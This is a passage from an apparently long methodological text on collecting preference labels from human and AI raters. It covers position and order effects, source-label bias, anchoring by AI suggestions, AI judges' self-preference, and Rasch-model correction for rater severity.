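AI raters are easier to test, because researchers can run every comparison in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first response was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and inexpensive models generally did worst. The researchers predicted that three models built for step-by-step reasoning (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2) would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

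Whether counterbalancing is enough depends on the size of the order effect. At 3.8 points, averaging over both orders would shrink the gaps between closely matched responses by less than 1%. At 19.2 points, it would shrink them by about 15%, and probably more, because the 19.2-point average includes lopsided pairs, which position influences less.

A rater that picks the first slot 50% of the time on average may still be affected by order, favoring the first slot in some pairs and the second in others. Many researchers therefore count reversals, cases in which a rater picks the same slot after the responses switch places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports reversal rates ranging from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

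Some of these reversals occur because an AI rater can give different answers to an identical question, not because of position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. The order of the responses varied between runs, so position may account for some of the disagreement.

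Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored response A on 21 of the 29 questions, and attributes this to A coming first. But if the order really was random across the 50 runs, A came first only about half the time, so its wins would have more to do with the response itself than with its position.

If a rater's inconsistency is random, it should pick the first slot in both orders about as often as it picks the second slot in both orders. *BayesJudge* reports these counts for three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times in 794 pairs and the first slot both times in one. For GPT-4o-mini, the second slot was chosen both times in 273 pairs and the first in 27, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore strongly favored the second slot, while much of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's inconsistency could be random.

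Position bias in AI raters is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A constant position effect on the log-odds scale would produce that pattern. If coming first adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds of winning, an evenly matched response goes from winning 50% of the time to 62%, while one that would win 95% of the time goes only to 97%. So this finding alone doesn't show that raters rely more on position when a choice is difficult, though they may.

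Developers can also train an AI rater to give the same verdict in both orders, but a consistent rater is not necessarily accurate. For example, a rater that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

### Balanced, random and fixed orders

Removing position bias doesn't necessarily make an AI rater agree better with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different kind of order, the order in which possible scores are listed. Six models each scored one text at a time by choosing from a list of five described scores, and they favored certain positions in the list. Without position bias, each position would have received 20% of the choices. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%.

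The researchers compared three ways to obtain ten scores for each text. The balanced method listed the possible scores, 1 to 5, in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. The random method used ten random orders, and the fixed method used the usual order from 1 to 5 all ten times.

Balancing the order evens out the advantage of each position for any model, but its effect on agreement with human scores depended on how strong the model's position bias was. Compared with a fixed order, balanced orders raised the correlation with human scores by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B and by about 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. Across two datasets and six models, balancing gave a statistically detectable improvement in 8 of 12 cases. Where position bias was only a small part of the error, removing it left the model's other biases and any biases in the human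 scores.

Balancing the orders exactly worked little better than randomizing them, and in 10 of the 12 cases the researchers could not distinguish the two methods. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8%. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to run a few different orders than to repeat the same one.

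Instructions were less effective. Telling the models to ignore the order of the options barely changed the bias, and asking them to check each option step by step reduced it by only 8%. Including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

Order can change many individual decisions even when it barely affects the overall correlation. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues used the scores to rank four responses to each prompt, switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the top response changed for 21% to 38% of prompts, because small changes in score can reorder nearly tied responses. This matters if a developer trains on the highest-scoring response.

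Counterbalancing one kind of order also doesn't remove the effects of other kinds. When the models scored several qualities at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order in which the qualities were listed affected the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a quality within the list shifted its average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

### Order across a session

Human raters usually label many pairs in one sitting, and both when they see a pair and how the screen presents it can affect their judgment. In a tweet-labeling experiment, *Order effects in annotation tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that people's judgments changed with the order of the tweets.

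Order effects can have several causes. One is contrast, a carry-over effect in which a terrible answer makes the next one look better. Raters also get tired and learn as they work. For example, a rater who has just caught an invented citation may start checking citations, and so judge later pairs by a standard they didn't apply to earlier ones.

Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids some order effects that bias scores of single responses. If a tired rater becomes stricter and marks everything down by the same amount, the choice doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. A contrast effect that raises both responses equally also leaves the choice unchanged. But order effects can still change how raters compare responses. Tired raters may guess more often, rely more on which response came first, or be more easily impressed by length.

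Suppose fresh raters pick the better response 80% of the time on pairs of equal difficulty. In the second half of a session, they choose at random on 30% of pairs, so they pick the better response only 71% of the time. If every rater sees the pairs in the same order, the measured gap between responses, in log-odds, will be 1.39 for pairs in the first half and 0.90 for pairs in the second, even though the pairs are equally difficult.

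Shuffling the pairs separately for each rater removes this difference, giving each pair an expected share of 75.5% and a gap of 1.13. Giving every rater the same shuffled list would not, because the pairs would still appear in a fixed order. As with the order of responses, shuffling spreads the effect over the whole dataset without eliminating it.

A developer who records when each rater saw each pair can estimate the trend. The usual order term isn't enough, because fatigue doesn't push labels toward a particular response. A more suitable model would be

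$$\text{log-odds(A preferred to B)} = c_t\,(r_A - r_B) + \beta_t$$

where A comes first, $c_t$ measures how well raters distinguish the responses at time $t$ in the session, and $\beta_t$ is the advantage of first position at that time. If raters guess more as they tire, $c_t$ will fall. If they rely more on position, $\beta_t$ will move away from zero. Random order makes these terms possible to estimate, because the pairs that raters see late are no different on average from those they see early. Shorter sessions and breaks would reduce the fatigue itself.

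### Carry-over and adaptive selection

Carry-over from one pair to the next needs a different treatment because it depends on what came just before, not on how much time has passed. In a large shuffled dataset, any pair can follow any other, so carry-over won't consistently favor one model. But if only three people label a pair, only three preceding pairs affect its result, and all three may push it the same way. A balanced Latin square can even out immediate predecessors for a handful of items, but not for thousands. A more practical design sorts pairs into a few types, such as those with and without an obvious factual error, and has each type follow every other type equally often. Analysts can then estimate how a pair of one type affects the next.

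Counterbalancing fails when carry-over is stronger in one direction. Suppose a developer wants to know whether asking raters to check facts makes them more likely to choose the accurate response. Without carry-over, 60% choose it under the ordinary instructions and 75% under the fact-checking instructions. Every rater uses both sets of instructions, half in each order. Those who start with fact-checking keep doing it out of habit, so 70% of them choose the accurate response even under the ordinary instructions. The average for the ordinary instructions is then 65%, and the measured benefit is 10 points instead of 15.

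Comparing only the first half of each rater's session avoids this but discards half the data. Another solution is to assign each rater to only one condition. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues went further and had each participant judge only one debate, so no verdict could affect a later one. That is expensive for a developer who needs tens of thousands of labels.

Adaptive selection also conflicts with randomizing the order of pairs. It uses earlier labels to choose the next pair, often picking responses that seem evenly matched because those comparisons are the most informative. Raters then see the closest pairs late in the session, when they are more tired and also more practiced. If agreement falls, the developer can't tell whether the pairs were harder or the raters less careful. Fully shuffling the session would separate the two explanations, but the system could no longer use each answer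 to choose the next pair.

Working in batches is a reasonable compromise. The system uses the labels so far to choose a batch of pairs, shuffles the batch separately for each rater, and chooses the next batch only when that one is finished. Each batch can also include pairs drawn at random from the full pool. Earlier labels don't affect which of these pairs are chosen, so if raters' judgments of them shift over time, the raters have probably changed. Batching isn't needed to randomize the order of the two responses within a pair, because the system can set that order by coin flip after choosing the pair.

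## What should raters not be shown?

A study can hide from raters the names of the models, how other people voted, and which response an AI system recommends. Withholding this information removes its effect from every label, while randomizing it only balances the effect across labels.

Suppose 70% of raters would choose response A on their own, but 40% of raters, whatever their own view, accept any suggestion they see. If every rater sees A suggested, 82% choose A. If half see A suggested and half see B, 82% of the first group and 42% of the second choose A, an average of 62%. The suggestions no longer favor either response overall, but 40% of the labels still copy a suggestion, and the log-odds of choosing A fall from 0.85 to 0.49. If raters see no suggestions, 70% choose A and every label reflects the rater's own view.

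Source labels are also awkward to randomize. A truthful label always accompanies the same response, so its effect is confounded with the response's quality. To separate the two, a study has to give some raters false labels. Researchers can do this in a short experiment and tell the raters afterward, but a developer who relies on the same raters for months would risk losing their trust.

### Labels that name the author

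Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used false labels to measure how much a source label affects raters' choices. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a book in which Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which passage in each pair better matched a named style. One group of people saw no labels, another saw correct source labels and a third saw the labels reversed. The AI models judged passages under all three conditions.

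With no labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. The share fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the AI passage was labeled as human. The two labeled conditions differed by 13.7 points, but each differed from the unlabeled result by only six to eight. Between the same two labeled conditions, the AI raters' share changed by 34.3 points, from 29.8% to 64.1%.

People can be just as suggestible as those AI raters. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with paid online workers on three tasks closer to everyday chatbot use and found swings of 32 to 37 points.

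| Raters and task | AI text chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| AI models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| People, rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| People, news summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
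| People, persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

In the literary study, balancing the labels would have given nearly the right total for people, since the two labeled conditions average 54.7%. The attenuation rule also applies here, with the swing as *D*. A 13.7-point swing would shrink the measured gap between closely matched passages by about 2%, and a 34.3-point swing would shrink it by about 12%.

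The individual preference labels would be much less trustworthy than the total. In a second experiment, 14 AI models judged the same pairs with correct and reversed source labels. Reversing the source labels changed the model's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases, though some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. The models' written justifications changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction passage when the source labels were correct and called them excessive when the labels were reversed. A developer who reads raters' justifications to check their choices could therefore miss the influence of a source label entirely.

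The label effect also depended on the passage. For a passage in Cockney dialect, the AI raters chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time with correct labels and 90% with reversed ones. Reversing the labels on the same pair shifted people's choices by about 12 percentage points. When an effect varies this much with content, balancing the labels distorts some comparisons far more than others, as balancing presentation order does.

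Part of the 13.7-point effect in people may be due to Queneau's fame, because the human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)". Haverals and Martin tested the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" only with AI raters, which showed much the same bias as before.

### Why one study found no label effect

Todasco and Cesare (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and, in *Know Your Author*, reported no reliable effect of author labels on story ratings. Each of the 254 participants read one of two stories, both about 200 words long and written by Claude. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown with no author line. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author line.

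The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If people compared two texts by forming a separate impression of each, and those impressions varied as much as the fiction study's ratings did, a 13.7-point swing in choices would equal a gap of about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. The fiction study measured a gap of 0.20 between the human and AI labels, but given its sample size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.64. It therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the literary study's, though it makes a much larger one unlikely in that setting.

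The designs also differed in ways that could change the effect. A forced choice shows the "human" and "AI" labels side by side, while a reader who sees one story has no second label to compare. Many readers also barely noticed the label; 43 of the 300 people recruited couldn't correctly recall it and were left out of the analysis.

A label's average effect can also be near zero even though some raters react to it. Participants who felt negative about AI were more willing to recommend a story labeled as human-written than one labeled as AI-written, but those who felt positive showed no such difference. Showing source labels in a preference study could therefore make the results depend on how the recruited raters feel about AI.

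Rating texts one at a time doesn't always weaken the effect of a source label. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people scored the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Each person saw either one source label on all the comments or no labels. Comments with a logical fallacy averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. The human label cut the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. If this also happens when people compare responses, a source label could make raters worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, even if both responses carry it.

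The three AI models in that study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly reacted to the labels. In the literary study, by contrast, the AI models were the more suggestible raters. This could be because most of the models there were older, or because judging literary style leaves more room for interpretation than spotting a fallacy. A developer who wants to show source labels would have to test their effect on its own raters and task, and hiding the labels makes that test unnecessary.

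### What blinding lets through

Raters can still react to the way a response is written. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested this by writing the same advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. The facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation were the same in all three versions. Each of the 285 participants rated four pieces of advice on ten qualities.

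When no source was shown, participants could still tell the styles apart, and they rated the expert version above the AI version on eight of the ten qualities. The largest gap, in how well the advice fitted the person's situation, was 0.6 standard deviations. Adding correct source labels changed the ratings little. Participants may have already worked out the source from the style, or they may have preferred the expert style without thinking about who wrote it. Nobody asked them to guess the source, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

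Blinding has failed only if raters recognize an AI's style and mark the text down for being AI. If they find the expert version clearer, they are responding to style as part of the content, which blinding is not meant to prevent.

When Zhu and colleagues did ask raters to identify the human text, the raters performed close to chance. They were right about 50% of the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 57% for news summaries. Guesses this inaccurate would bias preferences very little. Even if raters trusted their guesses as much as a printed label, guessing correctly 57% of the time instead of 50% would give the human summaries an advantage of only about 2.6 points, which is 7% of the 37.3-point swing. At 90% accuracy, the advantage would be about 15 points.

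AI raters favor their own model's writing even when they can't see its name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a model that ranked its own answer highly didn't count as biased if the others ranked it just as highly. On average, the models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

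The researchers repeated the rankings on 200 of the questions with the names visible. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. The models may recognize their own writing, or they may judge answers by the same standards they use to write them. Physicians haven't yet finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear whether each model overrates its own answers or the other models underrate them.

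Names have mattered more in other tests. According to *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude preferred its own responses 46.7% of the time with no labels and 60% with correct labels. The effect of a name varies between sets of models, so hiding it is still worthwhile. A developer who uses AI raters should also choose some from model families that didn't write the responses.

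These findings limit what a blind comparison of AI models can establish. On a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two unnamed chatbots, a chatbot may still win because of its style. Regular users may also recognize a chatbot from patterns in its answers, such as the headings it uses or the way it ends an answer, and vote for the brand.

Developers can remove some clues to a response's source by discarding responses in which a model names itself and displaying both responses in the same font and layout. To check how well the blinding worked, they can ask raters after the last pair to guess who wrote a few of the responses. Asking earlier would draw attention to the source. Zhu and colleagues had raters guess before they chose, so even the group that saw no labels was already thinking about who wrote each response.

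### When an AI suggests the answer

A study can also withhold suggested answers. AI systems can propose a label for each item and leave people to approve or change it, which seems like a cheap way to keep human judgment in the process. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 sets of labels.

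The raters read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes, such as family influence or mistrust of vaccines, each one mentioned. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts. The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had picked, either as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI" or as options already highlighted. The researchers counted how many of GPT-4's suggestions a majority of the raters had also chosen.

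| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that at least 3 of 5 raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggestions that at least 4 of 5 raters also chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| Suggestions that all 5 raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (average F1 score) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Seeing the suggestions doubled the share of them that a majority of raters endorsed. Highlighting them on the screen raised unanimous agreement the most, from 8% to 38%. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did little to prevent this, since majority agreement was at least 81% in all three groups. Suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a somewhat weaker effect, and a majority endorsed 65% of them.

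The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Without the suggestions, a majority of raters found people basing health decisions on data in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it one of the rarest themes. With the text suggestions, the number rose to 19.

Raters who saw the suggestions also took longer, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They were more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions that checked their understanding.

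The last row of the table compares GPT-4's labels with the majority's. The F1 score combines the share of the majority's labels that the model found with the share of the model's labels that the majority also chose, and 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when raters saw its suggestions, although its own labels hadn't changed. Raters had moved toward its answers, so the second score partly measures GPT-4 against itself. A developer who tests an AI rater against human labels will get a similarly inflated score if people saw that AI's suggestions first. A different AI rater's score may also be inflated, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than either did with unassisted people.

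Some of the shift could be an improvement, since the suggestions may have pointed out themes that raters had missed. The experiment can't show whether it was, because the standard of comparison was the unassisted majority instead of an expert answer key. Suggestions also save more effort when raters pick from 20 themes than they would when raters choose between two responses. The shift may therefore be a different size for preference labels, but the accuracy score would still be circular.

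### Who accepts a wrong suggestion

Survey researchers use the term "dependent verification" for checking an answer that someone else has already given, and they have long known that the checker tends to accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI suggestions in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each figure was presented as an AI's answer, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

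People with a favorable view of AI missed more of the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. If the same holds for preference data, human raters who check an AI's work will catch its careless mistakes more reliably than its conceptual ones. But the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people would have made on their own.

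Participants also rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, when rejecting took more work because they had to enter the right figure. A labeling screen that asks for a written reason only when the rater disagrees with the AI could similarly bias the labels toward agreement.

Some participants saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the other seven. Seeing an AI fail a few times at the start may therefore not make raters more careful later.

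### Protecting the first judgment

The most reliable control is to have raters answer before they see any suggestion. In an experiment on shopping decisions, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews either before or after the reviews. The summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews were about equally influential in either position. Participants also tended to underestimate the summary's effect on them, so asking raters whether a suggestion swayed them is a poor substitute for controlling when they see it.

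Raters who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion can still be swayed by it afterward. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and answered again. In their final answers, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who started at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up a little under halfway between them. The AI's estimate influenced the experts whether it made their answers better or worse, and the influence was stronger under time pressure. A study that asks for two answers should therefore save the first and not let raters change it. The second can serve as a separate measure of the advice's effect.

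A developer that shows raters AI suggestions from the start should keep a randomly chosen control group that never sees them. Without one, it can't tell good suggestions from merely persuasive ones, since both raise agreement with the AI. The group can be small. If unassisted raters agree with the AI half the time and suggestions raise this to 60%, about 200 unassisted labels give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided they come from many different raters and there are thousands of assisted labels to compare them with.

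A labeling project should also hide vote counts and earlier labels at least until the rater has answered, because other raters' answers are suggestions too. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people conformed more to the majority view of an online discussion when they saw what percentage of commenters agreed. If raters see earlier labels, the third label on a pair partly reflects the first two, and agreement among the three no longer shows that the raters reached the same view independently.

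Worked examples in the instructions can also anchor raters' judgments. If the better response in every example is the longer one, raters may conclude that longer answers should win. Most projects can't withhold examples, because raters need them to understand the task, but they can vary them. A developer could write several sets of examples, each with both longer and shorter winners, and assign the sets to raters at random. If raters who saw different sets judge the same pairs differently, the examples are shaping the labels.

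### The cost of withholding help

Hiding a suggestion from raters also withholds any correct information in it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this loss at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. People working alone correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Raters who never see the fact-checker's findings will sometimes reward a confidently stated falsehood that they could have caught with them.

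On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that raters got about 85% of the 280 right. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

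Showing raters the evidence but not the conclusion is a good compromise for preference data, at least where accuracy is part of the target judgment. It isn't neutral, because the AI still decides which evidence to quote. It may also stop being useful, since as the raters gained experience, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made their judgments worse. A developer would need to compare assisted and unassisted raters periodically, which is another reason to keep a control group.

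Hiding the source can slow raters down. In the literary study, people took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them. The extra time may be worthwhile if it means that raters were reading more closely instead of relying on the author's name. Blinding can also make a test less useful for predicting how satisfied people will be with a branded product, because it leaves out the name, which is part of what they will experience.

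### Anchors inside the responses

Some anchors can't be hidden from raters without changing the response they have to judge. Suppose a user asks for the height of a mountain, and one response says 4,810 meters while the other says 4,180. A rater who doesn't know the answer may take the first figure as the standard and distrust the second. Swapping the order balances which figure comes first, but each rater still reads one before the other.

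Raters can protect themselves in such cases by looking up the height before they read either response, much as they would answer before seeing a suggestion. This works only for questions that have an answer to look up. For a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague, raters have nothing outside the two responses to judge them against, so the first one they read will help shape their idea of a good answer. The detective debates posed a similar problem, since participants could judge the case only from arguments meant to persuade them.

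## Can differences between raters be removed by training, assignment or sampling?

Raters differ in severity, meaning how strictly they score, and this can distort a comparison even when every rater is careful and consistent. Suppose response A deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale and response B deserves a 4. A strict rater scores everything one point too low, and a lenient rater scores everything one point too high. A's measured lead then depends on who scores which response.

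| Who scores A | Who scores B | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | Lenient rater | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Lenient rater | Strict rater | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Strict rater | Strict rater | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Lenient rater | Lenient rater | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If the strict rater always scores one model's responses and the lenient rater always scores the other's, every comparison matches the top row, and collecting more scores doesn't help. If a coin flip decides who scores each response, all four rows are equally likely. A's lead then averages the correct 1 point, but any one comparison can be two points off. Over 100 pairs of responses, random assignment alone would typically shift the average lead by 0.14 points. If one rater scores both responses, only the bottom two rows are possible, and A leads by 1 every time.

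In preference labeling, the same rater judges both responses, so the rater's severity lowers both equally and cancels out. The Bradley–Terry model therefore needs no term for severity.

Rater severity can still affect the data through the answer options. A lenient rater may give two excellent responses a 7 each, which hides the difference between them. In the NVIDIA project, where a single rater's rejection removed a pair, strict raters probably had more influence on which pairs stayed in the dataset. Raters also differ in how readily they choose "much better" over "slightly better", so labels of preference strength partly reflect the rater's habits.

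### Training raters to score alike

Testing companies have dealt with differences in rater severity for decades, because an exam is unfair if a student's grade depends on who marks it. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) points out that these companies use large pools of experienced raters, in which big differences seem to be uncommon. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects. These raters may be fewer and less well trained, so a few unusual ones can have more influence.

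The usual remedy is rater calibration. Raters score shared examples and discuss their reasons. They then score reference items, for which experts have already agreed on the scores, and get feedback on where their scores differ from the experts'. During the project, the organizers mix in more reference items to catch drift, a gradual change in a rater's standards. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, also recommends monitoring raters' severity for drift.

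Training can narrow the differences without eliminating them. Twenty teachers in Iran scored students' spoken English before training, immediately afterward and again two months later. The gap between the strictest and most lenient teacher fell from 3.69 to 2.31 on the log-odds scale, then widened slightly to 2.54. Differences in the students' ability accounted for 45% of the variation in scores before training, 67% just after it and 62% at two months. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the teachers heard different students each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

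A similar training program had a different effect on eleven primary school teachers. Their scoring became more consistent, but they differed more in severity. This would still be an improvement for preference data, because a rater's stable severity cancels out when the same rater judges both responses, while erratic scoring does not.

### Agreement with the trainer

Calibration can also produce agreement by teaching raters the trainer's preferences. Suppose 60% of both raters and users prefer concise answers to detailed ones. The trainer also likes concise answers, and after training 90% of raters choose them. Two raters picked at random now agree 82% of the time instead of 52%, which could be mistaken for a large gain in quality. The score gap in favor of concise answers has grown from 0.41 to 2.20, so the labels no longer match users' preferences.

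This can look the same as a real improvement in agreement statistics, because raters can agree on a biased judgment. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) is about data for educational AI, but its advice applies here too. It recommends using low agreement to find where a concept needs refining, instead of setting a level that the data must reach. It also recommends reporting how raters settled their disagreements, and letting an item keep more than one label if reasonable people see it differently.

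Reference items are therefore safest for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a response contains an invented citation. For matters of taste, a developer can check the effect of training by having a random group of raters label some pairs without being trained. If trained raters make fewer factual mistakes but otherwise choose as the untrained group does, the training has probably worked as intended. If they also prefer shorter answers than the untrained group does, the developer needs evidence that users share that preference.

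### A model with a term for severity

Instead of training severity away, analysts can estimate it and subtract it. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989 for exams with human markers. It gives the log-odds that a rater chooses one score instead of the score just below it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

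- $\theta_n$ is the quality of response *n*, which the analyst wants to know.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question *i*. If raters give high marks for clarity more freely than for accuracy, accuracy has the larger $\delta$.
- $\lambda_j$ is the severity of rater *j*.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score *k*, or how hard it is to get from the score below to this one.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0.2. For an average rater, whose severity is 0, the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 0.8, so when the rater gives one of these two scores, it is a 5 about 69% of the time. For the same response, a strict rater with a severity of 0.8 chooses the 5 50% of the time, and a lenient rater with a severity of −0.8 chooses it about 83% of the time.

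If one rater answers the same question about two responses, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the terms for the rater and the question, leaving only the difference in quality, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Those terms are useful when different people score different responses.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version that gives each rater their own thresholds. This captures centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. Such a rater's thresholds for the lowest and highest scores are far apart, so only a terrible response gets a 1 and only a superb one gets a 7. Subtracting a single severity figure would not correct this, because the rater is too generous to bad responses and too harsh on good ones.

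### Why raters must share items

The model can separate rater strictness from response quality only if raters have items in common. In the top row of the table, the strict rater gives A a 4 and the lenient rater gives B a 5. These scores fit exactly if the raters are equally strict and B is better by one point, but also if A is better by one point and the strict rater scores two points lower than the lenient one.

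Suppose both raters also score a third response, C, and the strict rater gives it a 3 while the lenient rater gives it a 5. Adjusting the comparison between A and B for this two-point difference puts A ahead by one point. In practice, raters need to share several items, because any one score also contains random error.

Analysts can compare two raters who scored none of the same responses if other raters link them. For example, if Ana and Ben both score some responses, and Ben and Carla both score others, analysts can compare Ana with Carla through Ben, though each extra link adds error. But if a project splits its raters into two groups that never score the same responses, analysts can't compare raters across the groups this way, even if raters within each group overlap.

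Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built these links into a project with 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 paid online workers. Workers answered ten questions about each comment they saw, including whether it was insulting and whether it called for violence. Each worker could read only a tiny fraction of the comments, so the researchers had to plan the overlap between workers.

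They sorted the comments into groups of four that ranged from supportive to hateful, and randomly placed each group in four workers' batches. Each of these comments therefore had four reviews, and each worker shared comments with several others. Each batch of 26 also had six reference comments, drawn from six levels of hatefulness in a small set that many workers reviewed. The shared comments linked all the workers in one network. The design also prevented any worker from seeing only mild or only extreme comments by chance, which would have made it hard to measure how that worker used the scale.

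The reference comments took up 23% of the labeling work, but they let the researchers estimate each worker's severity reliably. They calculated that 94% of the variation in these estimates reflected real differences between workers, and the rest was error.

Under this approach, workers can label well and still disagree. If one worker is much stricter than another, the model predicts that they will give the same comment different scores. Kennedy and colleagues therefore looked for workers who applied their own standard consistently, and removed those whose answers fitted no stable pattern. Selecting workers only for agreement might have removed the strict and lenient ones instead.

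### Correcting human scores

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its early RLHF work. Fifteen raters scored summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, several kinds of AI model and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

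T5 had the best raw averages of the AI models that wrote summaries. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

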